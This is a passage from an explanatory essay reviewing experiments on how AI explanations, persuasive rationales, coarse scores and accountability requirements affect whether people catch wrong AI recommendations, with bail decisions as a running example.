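In each dermatology experiment, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's advice first and then reconsidered the image with the advice hidden. By the second round, when everyone had received the same information, the two groups had nearly the same accuracy in both experiments.

The evidence that seeing the advice first is harmful comes from the share of participants who were deferential. Among members of the public, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. That is a difference of roughly four doctors, because the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and format, with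 about 19 in each.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for something similar in interviews. The precaution seems sensible, but these experiments only weakly support it.

### Turning up the persuasion

If fluent explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should have larger effects. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this on 320 laypeople in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

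Explanations led people to follow predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation makes people follow both its right and its wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which is easy to miss.

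### Explanations that helped people catch errors

One experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the opposite. It gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other three groups also saw one addition: ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations by a human expert, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study.

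| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This result is better than the accountability hypothesis predicts, which is only that people will follow fewer wrong answers. However, they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

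Each group had 20 people, who together gave 80 answers to questions that the AI got wrong. The group that saw only the AI's answer got 22 of those right, and the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations got 38 right. The difference is substantial, but a few unusually good or bad participants could account for much of it. The paper also reports identical test statistics for differences in error correction and in accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

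The same paper found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

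In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also received advice from different AI systems, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

### Why do the results differ?

Averages across many studies hide these differences. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations did not improve people's performance compared with the AI's prediction alone. A larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, also found no significant effect of including explanations. An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, that they help in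 some tasks and harm in others, or that they raise a and b together.

A plausible reason for the differences is that readers can check some explanations more easily than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border may not know how irregular is too irregular. A screener with two and a half minutes can't easily disprove a claim that a proposal is of poor quality. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, mentioned earlier, makes the same point about checking.

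This account fits the visual puzzles less well, because everything needed to solve them was also on the screen. Comparing a paragraph with a visual pattern may be harder than comparing it with another text, but the experiments did not test that.

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* distinguishes information that bears directly on the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, from information that can help indirectly, such as a list of influential factors. The list helps only people who know how to use it to get more out of the information they already have.

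The evidence on expertise is mixed. Medical training seemed to make people rely less on the AI, but in the MIT Solve experiment, the advice's effect on experts did not differ significantly overall from its effect on others. The experts there knew the program and its standards, but they were judging quality, so they had no medical fact or rule of logic with which to refute the rationale.

The LSAT experiment also used a newer model, ChatGPT-5, while the MIT Solve, dermatology and persuasion experiments used versions of GPT-4, which are several generations old. A better model might write explanations that are easier to check, or it might write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. None of these experiments gave the same people the same task with explanations from both an older and a newer model.

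For Daniel's judge, the ability to check seems the most useful of these possibilities. The judge can use the court file to check whether "pending charge" is still true, but not whether "regular in-person contact will help him return" is true. The second claim is closer to the judgments of quality on which the MIT Solve screeners deferred. This is an inference from other tasks, and nobody has tested it on judges.

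### Can explanations reveal a biased recommendation?

A recommendation can also be wrong because the system treats groups differently. In the bail study described earlier, law students mostly refused to trust a model when they could see that it used race and gender. But they were deciding whether to approve the model, which is a different task from using its advice to decide cases.

Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl studied the second task. According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, their AI system predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies and decided whether to override the prediction. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", or words associated with gender, such as "he" or "she".

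Highlighting gendered words raised the rate at which participants overrode predictions by 4.5 percentage points, but those overrides were no more accurate. Participants reacted to the highlighted words and could not tell which predictions were wrong. The explanations also affected how fair participants thought the system was, and those who thought it fairer tended to follow it more. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, participants accepted more of the errors that matched gender stereotypes.

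People who override correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate can still make results more equal. Suppose the system labels 40 women as teachers, but 20 of them are professors. If people override a quarter of these predictions at random, they correct five errors and create five new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the number of female professors mislabeled as teachers falls from 20 to 15. This is an improvement only if mistaking a professor for a teacher is worse than the reverse.

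Bias is harder to catch when a model uses a proxy, a permitted fact that carries information about a prohibited one, like the district in the earlier county example. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Navita Goyal and colleagues found that explanations helped people notice bias when the model used the protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to increase agreement with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the model's bias and the link between the proxy and the protected attribute helped them recognize the indirect bias and make fairer decisions. A list of influential factors would not have supplied this information, which came from someone who had already examined the model's bias.

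Lenders may have a good reason to override a prediction that they believe is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalized female or non-white borrowers. Those overrides were mistakes if the goal is profit, but they may have been what human review is for if the lender must not penalize borrowers for race or sex. Researchers have to decide which goal applies before they can count any of these recommendations as wrong.

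## Why can a weak explanation persuade, and why do some people avoid explanations?

In the experiments on start-up proposals and skin images, written explanations led people to follow wrong advice more often. One possible reason is that people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

### "Because I have to make copies"

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic evidence, an experiment at a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people just before they paid for their copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter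 had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

For small favors, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to any request that comes with a reason. For large favors, the empty reason had no effect, presumably because people had more to lose and listened to what the experimenter said.

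Popular accounts often leave out the results for large favors. Gelman (2024) criticizes these accounts in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* and shows how noisy the data are. For small favors, the effect of the empty reason was a difference of five people, or 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favor is weaker still (33 points, with a standard error of 19). One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. Folkes ran similar experiments in 1985 and did not find the same result, but used different reasons. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular one.

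Even taken at face value, the experiment does not imply that judges would accept empty reasons, because jailing or releasing someone is a much weightier decision than whether to grant a small favor. But a judge with forty files to get through in a morning might give some of them as little thought as a small favor.

### Empty explanations from a machine

Researchers have since tried empty explanations, which they call placebic, on users of AI systems. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a program that recommends food. Thirty people saw its recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But the groups were small, and the result is about how much people trusted the program, not how much they relied on it.

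Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews one study in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often, and two in which they improved people's attitudes only when they seemed to come from a human. In the paper's own work with chess puzzles, people who received useful explanations did better on later tests than people who received empty ones. Yet *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that users rated the two kinds as equally satisfying. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown the difference in usefulness.

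Bad explanations can also make people trust a system less. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate an image-recognition system's accuracy. Most people have opinions about songs and can see what is in a photograph, so they may have noticed that the explanations were flawed. People are less likely to notice flaws when they can't judge the subject themselves, as when someone can't tell a mole from a melanoma.

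Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations that belonged to a different case. Their system forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and readers had to estimate how far off each forecast was. The readers also had the real figures, so they could have spotted the mismatch. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for another week. The rise with the mismatched explanations fell just short of statistical significance. Accuracy in the same three conditions was 45%, 48% and 46%, which are not significantly different.

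In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs, for example by entering very low consumption for winter weeks, and asked readers which forecasts were unreliable. Explanations raised the share of reliable forecasts that readers accepted (a) from 95% to 98%, and the share of unreliable forecasts they accepted (b) from 70% to 85%. Acceptance of unreliable forecasts rose more because the explanations described the corrupted figures as if they were normal.

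These readers were language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1), which the researchers used as stand-ins for people. The results show that a fluent explanation can distract a reader from a visible error, but they don't show how often this happens to humans.

### Feeling that one understands

An explanation may also persuade because it makes readers think they understand a system better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them work, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge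 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts make it work. Daniel's judge might know that a higher score means higher risk and that a pending charge raises it. The judge could use the PSA with that knowledge, but couldn't work out from it that the recommendation would have been stricter if Daniel had been 22.

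*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of loan scores. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and colored shading that showed the SHAP value of each fact about the borrower. The researchers observed 40 people in person and then repeated the study online with 107. Both groups felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them on it.

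Chromik and colleagues suspect that people who can name a model's inputs think they know how it combines them. This model used only seven facts, but it combined them through 100 decision trees. A fact could therefore matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another, and people can't see that pattern in sixteen shaded rows.

People can also have the illusion of understanding before they see any explanation. In *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about automated decisions, only 4 of 24 participants initially said they didn't understand the system well. After the researchers answered their questions, only one participant said they didn't understand it well, explaining, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it."

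*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested how well participants understood both what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. With the types of explanation they found easiest, participants understood the contents well but misjudged the gaps. A partial explanation can therefore seem clear to people who don't realize what is missing.

### Nguyen's argument about clarity

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) offers a reason why this might stop people from checking. The argument in *The Seductions of Clarity* runs as follows:

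- Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough.
- They often go by feeling. They keep going while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear.
- A matter can seem clear to someone who has not understood it.
- So anyone who can make an idea seem clear can get people to stop before they find its flaws.

To explain how someone could fake clarity, Nguyen describes what real understanding is like. People see connections between facts that seemed unrelated, and they can easily classify new cases and explain them to others. A conspiracy theory can provide the same experience, and its inventor has an advantage over an honest researcher because the theory doesn't have to fit the facts.

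Nguyen's other main example is the numbers that bureaucracies use to sum up complicated things. An agency may adopt a score for good reasons, such as handling thousands of cases consistently, and with no intent to deceive, but the score's simplicity can still discourage questions. If that is right, the problem starts with the score itself. Daniel's "4" might seem so clear that the judge stops asking questions before reading any explanation.

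Nguyen supports the argument with research on fluency, or how easily people take in information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. An analysis by Reber and Unkelbach found that fluency is a good guide to whether a statement is true when most of the statements a person meets are true. Similarly, a judge who receives scores that are nearly all right loses little by stopping early.

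However, this research measured what people believed, while Nguyen's claim is about when they stop looking for more information. Nguyen calls the idea a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. One test would be to give people a score and a case file, vary how clearly the score is explained while keeping the information the same, and count how many documents they open. The experiments described so far did not do this. The closest result is from the skin-image study, where members of the public with written explanations were more confident in their wrong answers. The clarity of the explanations could have caused this by making people stop looking sooner, but so could their persuasive content.

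Nie (2024) considers a different possibility in *The dark side of clarity*, that a clear impression can sometimes compel belief. If so, people might still believe a clear explanation even after someone has persuaded them to keep checking.

Nguyen also notes that bad habits of thought last longer where mistakes are hard to see. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges will find out when a bridge collapses, but a judge who wrongly jails a defendant seldom learns of the mistake.

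### When is checking worth the effort?

Clarity can also reduce overreliance on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report a series of maze experiments in which the explanations that were easiest to understand reduced overreliance the most. They argue that people weigh, not always consciously, whether to do a task themselves, verify the AI's answer or just accept it.

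A simplified version of their account fits in one line. Let w be the reader's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, s the chance that checking would expose the error, L the loss from following a wrong recommendation and k the cost of checking. The reader checks when

w · s · L > k.

Suppose Daniel's judge thinks the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong and that checking the court record would reveal half of all errors. The judge would spend up to two hours to avoid a wrong decision, so checking is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes of the judge's time. If the record takes ten minutes to find, the judge accepts the recommendation without checking.

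An explanation could make the judge more or less likely to check. If it names the pending charge and links to its current status, checking might take only three minutes, and the judge would do it. But if a fluent rationale lowers the judge's estimate of the chance of error to 4%, checking is worth only 2.4 minutes, and the judge won't do it even with the link. A single explanation can have both effects. The link makes the judge more likely to catch a mistake, as the accountability hypothesis predicts, while the fluent rationale makes the judge complacent.

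In the maze experiments, an AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Among 340 online workers, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided.

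The researchers then varied how easy it was to spot the illegal move in the large mazes:

| Explanation | Overreliance in large mazes |
|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| Highlighted route | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Highlighted route that stops at the wall | Lower than with the suggestion alone, but not clearly lower than with the full route |
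| Highlighted route that turns blue after the wall | Lowest of all, at 0% |

The 0% figure comes from only 15 people. Even if 18% of all users would follow at least one wrong suggestion with the blue route, about 5% of groups of 15 would include no such person (0.82¹⁵).

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was higher. Each person earned 1 cent per correct answer in half of the large mazes and 50 cents in the other half. The inequality may explain the difference. If 20% of suggestions are wrong and checking always catches the error, a check is worth 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn those amounts in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds.

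This account could also explain the photocopier result, if people pay more attention to reasons when asked for a bigger favor. It fits the LSAT experiment and reconciles the maze results with Nguyen's argument. An explanation can be easy to read, easy to verify or both. The highlighted route through the maze was both, but "regular in-person contact will help him return" is only easy to read.

The mazes were an unusually favorable case, however, because the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. A wrong bail recommendation contains no such sign, and a SHAP list looks much the same whether the score is right or wrong. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that few explanations are much easier to check than the task itself and said that "maybe we need to build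 some."

Courts would also find it hard to raise the stakes in the right way, because L is the loss the decision-maker feels. Judges already risk public blame for releasing the wrong person, but when they jail someone who would have returned to court, nearly all the loss falls on the defendant.

### People who would rather not know

Explanations take effort to read and check, and they can also take away a comfortable excuse. In Chan's lending experiment, described earlier, participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk, and many of the participants could choose what they saw. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

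That gap of 35 percentage points does not measure willful ignorance, because some participants may have thought the prediction told them enough or not wanted to read more. The comparison between pay schemes is more informative. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to ask for the prediction, but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay.

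The difference between the pay schemes almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic facts with arbitrary details, and it shrank when they presented the explanation as purely financial information. So these participants were not avoiding information in general. An explanation might have shown them that the profitable choice relied on discrimination, and they would then have had to choose between fairness and their bonus. Without it, they could feel less guilty about following the prediction.

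A second experiment showed that people can also undervalue explanations by mistake. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labeled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

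This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it could show participants whether the gap was the reason for the label and therefore whether they had grounds to distrust the label. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

Daniel's judge could make the same mistake. After learning that the prosecutor has dropped the pending charge, the judge has more reason to find out how much that charge contributed to the score, but might feel well informed already and skip the explanation.

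### Deciding first

Many researchers want people to commit to their own judgment of a case before they see the AI's. By then, they have already done much of the work of checking the AI's judgment, and a disagreement is a sign that either they or the AI is wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* tested several such measures, known as cognitive forcing, including making people wait before they see an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective designs.

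Committing early can also make people stubborn, which may be one reason the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study disregarded the counterfactuals. The skin-image experiments, which varied the order directly, gave only weak support for deciding first.

Asking readers to explain the score in their own words before they rely on it might also help, given the illusion of explanatory depth. In Chromik and colleagues' study, testing people's understanding made them less sure of it, but the study did not examine whether they would then catch more wrong scores. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes giving people complementary explanations, so that each makes the others harder to misread.

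Chan found that lenders avoid explanations less when the explanations leave out race and gender, but such explanations can't reveal discrimination. A bank could instead show the full explanation by default, or stop tying the reviewer's bonus to repayment.

### Showing a coarser score

Another remedy is to give people less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that a decision-maker who misjudges how much weight to give a score can do better with a coarser version of it.

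Suppose a loan officer gives the AI too little weight and has slight doubts about an applicant. If the AI estimates a 55% chance of repayment, the officer rejects the loan, although approval is the better bet. If the screen shows only that the chance is above 50%, the officer approves, because as far as the officer knows, it could be 60% or 95%. The less precise message groups this case with others in which the officer would have followed the AI anyway.

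Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows what the officer has privately concluded about an applicant, and the officer misreads the full score, splitting the score into two categories at the right cutoff always leads to better decisions than showing the full score. Officers who weigh the evidence perfectly should see the full score. In practice, the designer rarely knows the officer's private view. The best cutoff is then roughly the score at which someone who had only the AI's score would approve the loan.

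They tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact score, and others learned only whether it was above a single threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under their theory, 50% was the best threshold, and the group given it was the most accurate. It beat the group with exact scores by 4 percentage points and the group without AI by 6. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores. The improvement closed 40% of the gap between the exact-score group and the best possible decisions, leaving about 6 points.

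However, the specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked. Their best strategy was to approve every loan above 50% and reject the rest, so the gain almost certainly came from following the AI more closely rather than from catching its errors. Daniel's judge may know about a dropped charge or a hospital stay, and would need to know how strong the AI's evidence is to weigh it against such facts. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which members of the public checked facts with AI help and did no better with coarser scores.

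The PSA's six-point scales are quick to read because they are coarse, but a judge who sees only Daniel's score for new arrests can't tell that it is at the edge of its band. A binary message, such as "higher risk", would hide even more. If Nguyen is right, the simpler message would also give the judge less reason to open the file.

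## Does having to give reasons make a decision-maker check the score?

The explanations discussed so far go from a system to the person deciding the case. Courts also demand reasons from that person, and Bovens's definition of accountability centers on this demand.

Expecting to be questioned could give a judge more reason to check the score. In the earlier example, a check was worth six minutes to Daniel's judge, but finding the court record took ten. If having to defend a wrong decision in public doubles L, the judge's loss from following a wrong recommendation, a check becomes worth twelve minutes, so the judge looks up the record.

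### A flight simulator with an unreliable adviser

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students at a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press.

A similar experiment in Skitka's *Automation* shows how badly people can do at this task without any accountability. Half of the 80 students had the aid, and they knew that it was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and only one student followed none,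 so b, the share of wrong advice that people follow, was about 0.65.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They could have caught its mistakes, since the correct reading was on the same screen. They responded correctly to 89 events out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it, so a supervisor who looked only at total performance would have seen no problem.

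In the accountability experiment, some students expected to explain and justify their performance afterward, and the researchers varied whether they would have to answer for their overall performance, accuracy, speed, or work with the joystick. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Having to answer for speed or joystick work did not reduce these errors.

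A judge whose superiors ask mainly about the backlog is being held accountable for speed. On this evidence, there is no reason to expect such a judge to check more scores.

The results with professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing it made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable did perform better, however. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But these feelings were not randomly assigned. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case a new reporting duty would not make careless pilots check more. Pilots may also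 already feel so answerable for their passengers that an experimenter's instructions add little, and judges may likewise already feel answerable for their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a combat simulation, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors only if they were not held accountable. This suggests that the accountable students relied partly on what they saw themselves, because people who just followed the aid would have done worse when it was less reliable.

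### Which audiences make people think?

Psychologists studied accountability long before anyone applied it to automated advice. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, most of them with students in laboratories. The results are mixed. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock worked out when accountability leads to careful, self-critical thought. Before people form an opinion, they need to learn that they will be accountable, and they should not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision rather than about a particular result.

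Few real arrangements meet all of these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that shows why timing and audience matter. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their views to another participant, who they were told was liberal, who they were told was conservative, or about whom they were told nothing. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterward. The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity,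 based on how many sides of an issue a person recognized and how well they connected them. For example, a flat statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, while a response that weighed the views of victims and offenders and then said when execution might be justified scored 5.

The results supported three predictions. The last column applies them to Daniel's judge:

| Situation | Typical response | Possible equivalent in court |
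|---|---|---|
| The audience's views are known and the person has not taken a position | Adopts the audience's view | The judge knows that the chief judge favors the PSA and follows it |
| The audience's views are unknown and the person has not taken a position | Anticipates objections | The judge looks up the pending charge in case somebody asks about it |
| The person has already taken a position | Defends it | The judge orders monthly meetings, then looks for facts that support them |

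Only the situation in the middle row leads to checking that would catch a wrong score. The experiment measured how people thought about political questions that have no correct answer, so it cannot show that complex thinking reduces mistakes.

Tetlock himself later doubted how well such findings carry over to institutions. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory experiments deliberately left people unsure what their evaluators considered a good procedure. Organizations usually have settled views on what the procedure should be. People who know the approved procedure can protect themselves by following it, even if it is flawed. If that procedure is to consult a validated tool, the safest way to justify a decision is to say that the tool recommended it.

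In business research, *Do the Right Thing* finds that managers who must justify themselves sometimes emphasize the information most acceptable to the people they answer to, which may not be the most accurate. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, applies a similar idea to algorithms, suggesting that managers who report to others may consider how much those people will value an algorithm's advice. In a court, this would add to the protection from blame that recommendations already give judges.

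Accountability can also make people worse at using evidence. According to Tetlock and Mellers's review in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, it can make people pay more attention to weak clues and favor reasoning that sounds plausible but is wrong. A fluent rationale attached to a score supplies that kind of reasoning. A judge who needs a reason to put in the order can copy the sentence about regular in-person contact, and so give the system's explanation as their own.

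Tetlock and Mellers argue that intelligence analysts can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, and that accountability can only change the mix of these errors unless it improves the analysts' information or how they process it. Similarly, pressure to justify decisions may only make a judge more suspicious of every score, as a general warning can, so an experiment on accountability has to report the rate a as well as b.

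### Reasons only for disagreeing

Some rules require decision-makers to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation. New Jersey's bail reform law, for example, requires judges to explain in the release order any departure from the recommended release conditions. This requirement works like the penalty for disagreement in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Overriding the recommendation takes time and attention, so a judge who is only slightly doubtful has a reason to agree. Allegheny County's rule had a similar effect, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation but not to open one.

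There is a good reason to require written reasons for overrides: Kentucky's judges overrode some ratings more often for Black defendants, and written reasons make that easier to detect. But if judges are also meant to catch wrong scores, they should have to give reasons for following a score too. One way to do this without burdening every hearing would be to announce that a reviewer will pick a tenth of all decisions at random and ask the judges to explain them, whether or not they followed the recommendation. Judges would know in advance that they might have to explain a decision, but not which one.

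The reviewer would also have to decide whether to ask about process, results, or both. Lerner and Tetlock favor questions about process. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer for their process searched more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who had to answer for results. They also note that those answering for process were typically interviewed, which may have made them feel respected, while those answering for results often got only a bonus for good results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, found that people who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone.

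Bail judges could not easily copy the forecasters, who eventually learn what happened in every case, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. If reviewers graded judges on results, they would see the crimes of released defendants but not the unnecessary jailings, so a judge could get a perfect grade by releasing nobody. Asking judges how they reached their decisions avoids this problem, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can turn into rituals for keeping critics away. A checkbox reading "I have considered the risk score" would be an example of such a ritual.

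Some evidence from public officials is more encouraging. Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to help the regulators remember the information accurately and avoid giving extra weight to whatever they had read last. A judge would need to do both to notice that a court record contradicts a score, although the regulators had no score to check.

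### Judges' reasons can be post-hoc too

A demand for reasons assumes that people can report what moved them. Two well-known studies of bail suggest that judges often can't.

*Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (1975), by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni, compared how San Diego judges set bail for invented defendants and in real hearings. With the invented defendants, the judges took account of local ties and criminal record as well as the prosecutor's recommendation. In real hearings, the prosecutor's recommendation dominated and local ties mattered little. A judge who explained bail decisions based on the exercise would have described the law reasonably well but the real hearings poorly.

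In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami analyzed bail decisions by magistrates in two London courts. Most magistrates are trained volunteers, not lawyers. They typically said they weighed all the evidence about each defendant, but very simple rules predicted more than 80% of their decisions. In one court, the rule predicted conditions or custody if the prosecution opposed bail or requested conditions, or if an earlier court or the police had imposed conditions or custody. Otherwise, it predicted unconditional bail. The rule used only what other people had already requested or decided, so the magistrates may have been deferring to recommendations long before computers offered any.

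These findings fit the broader argument in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) that people form opinions faster, and on less evidence, than they expect to.

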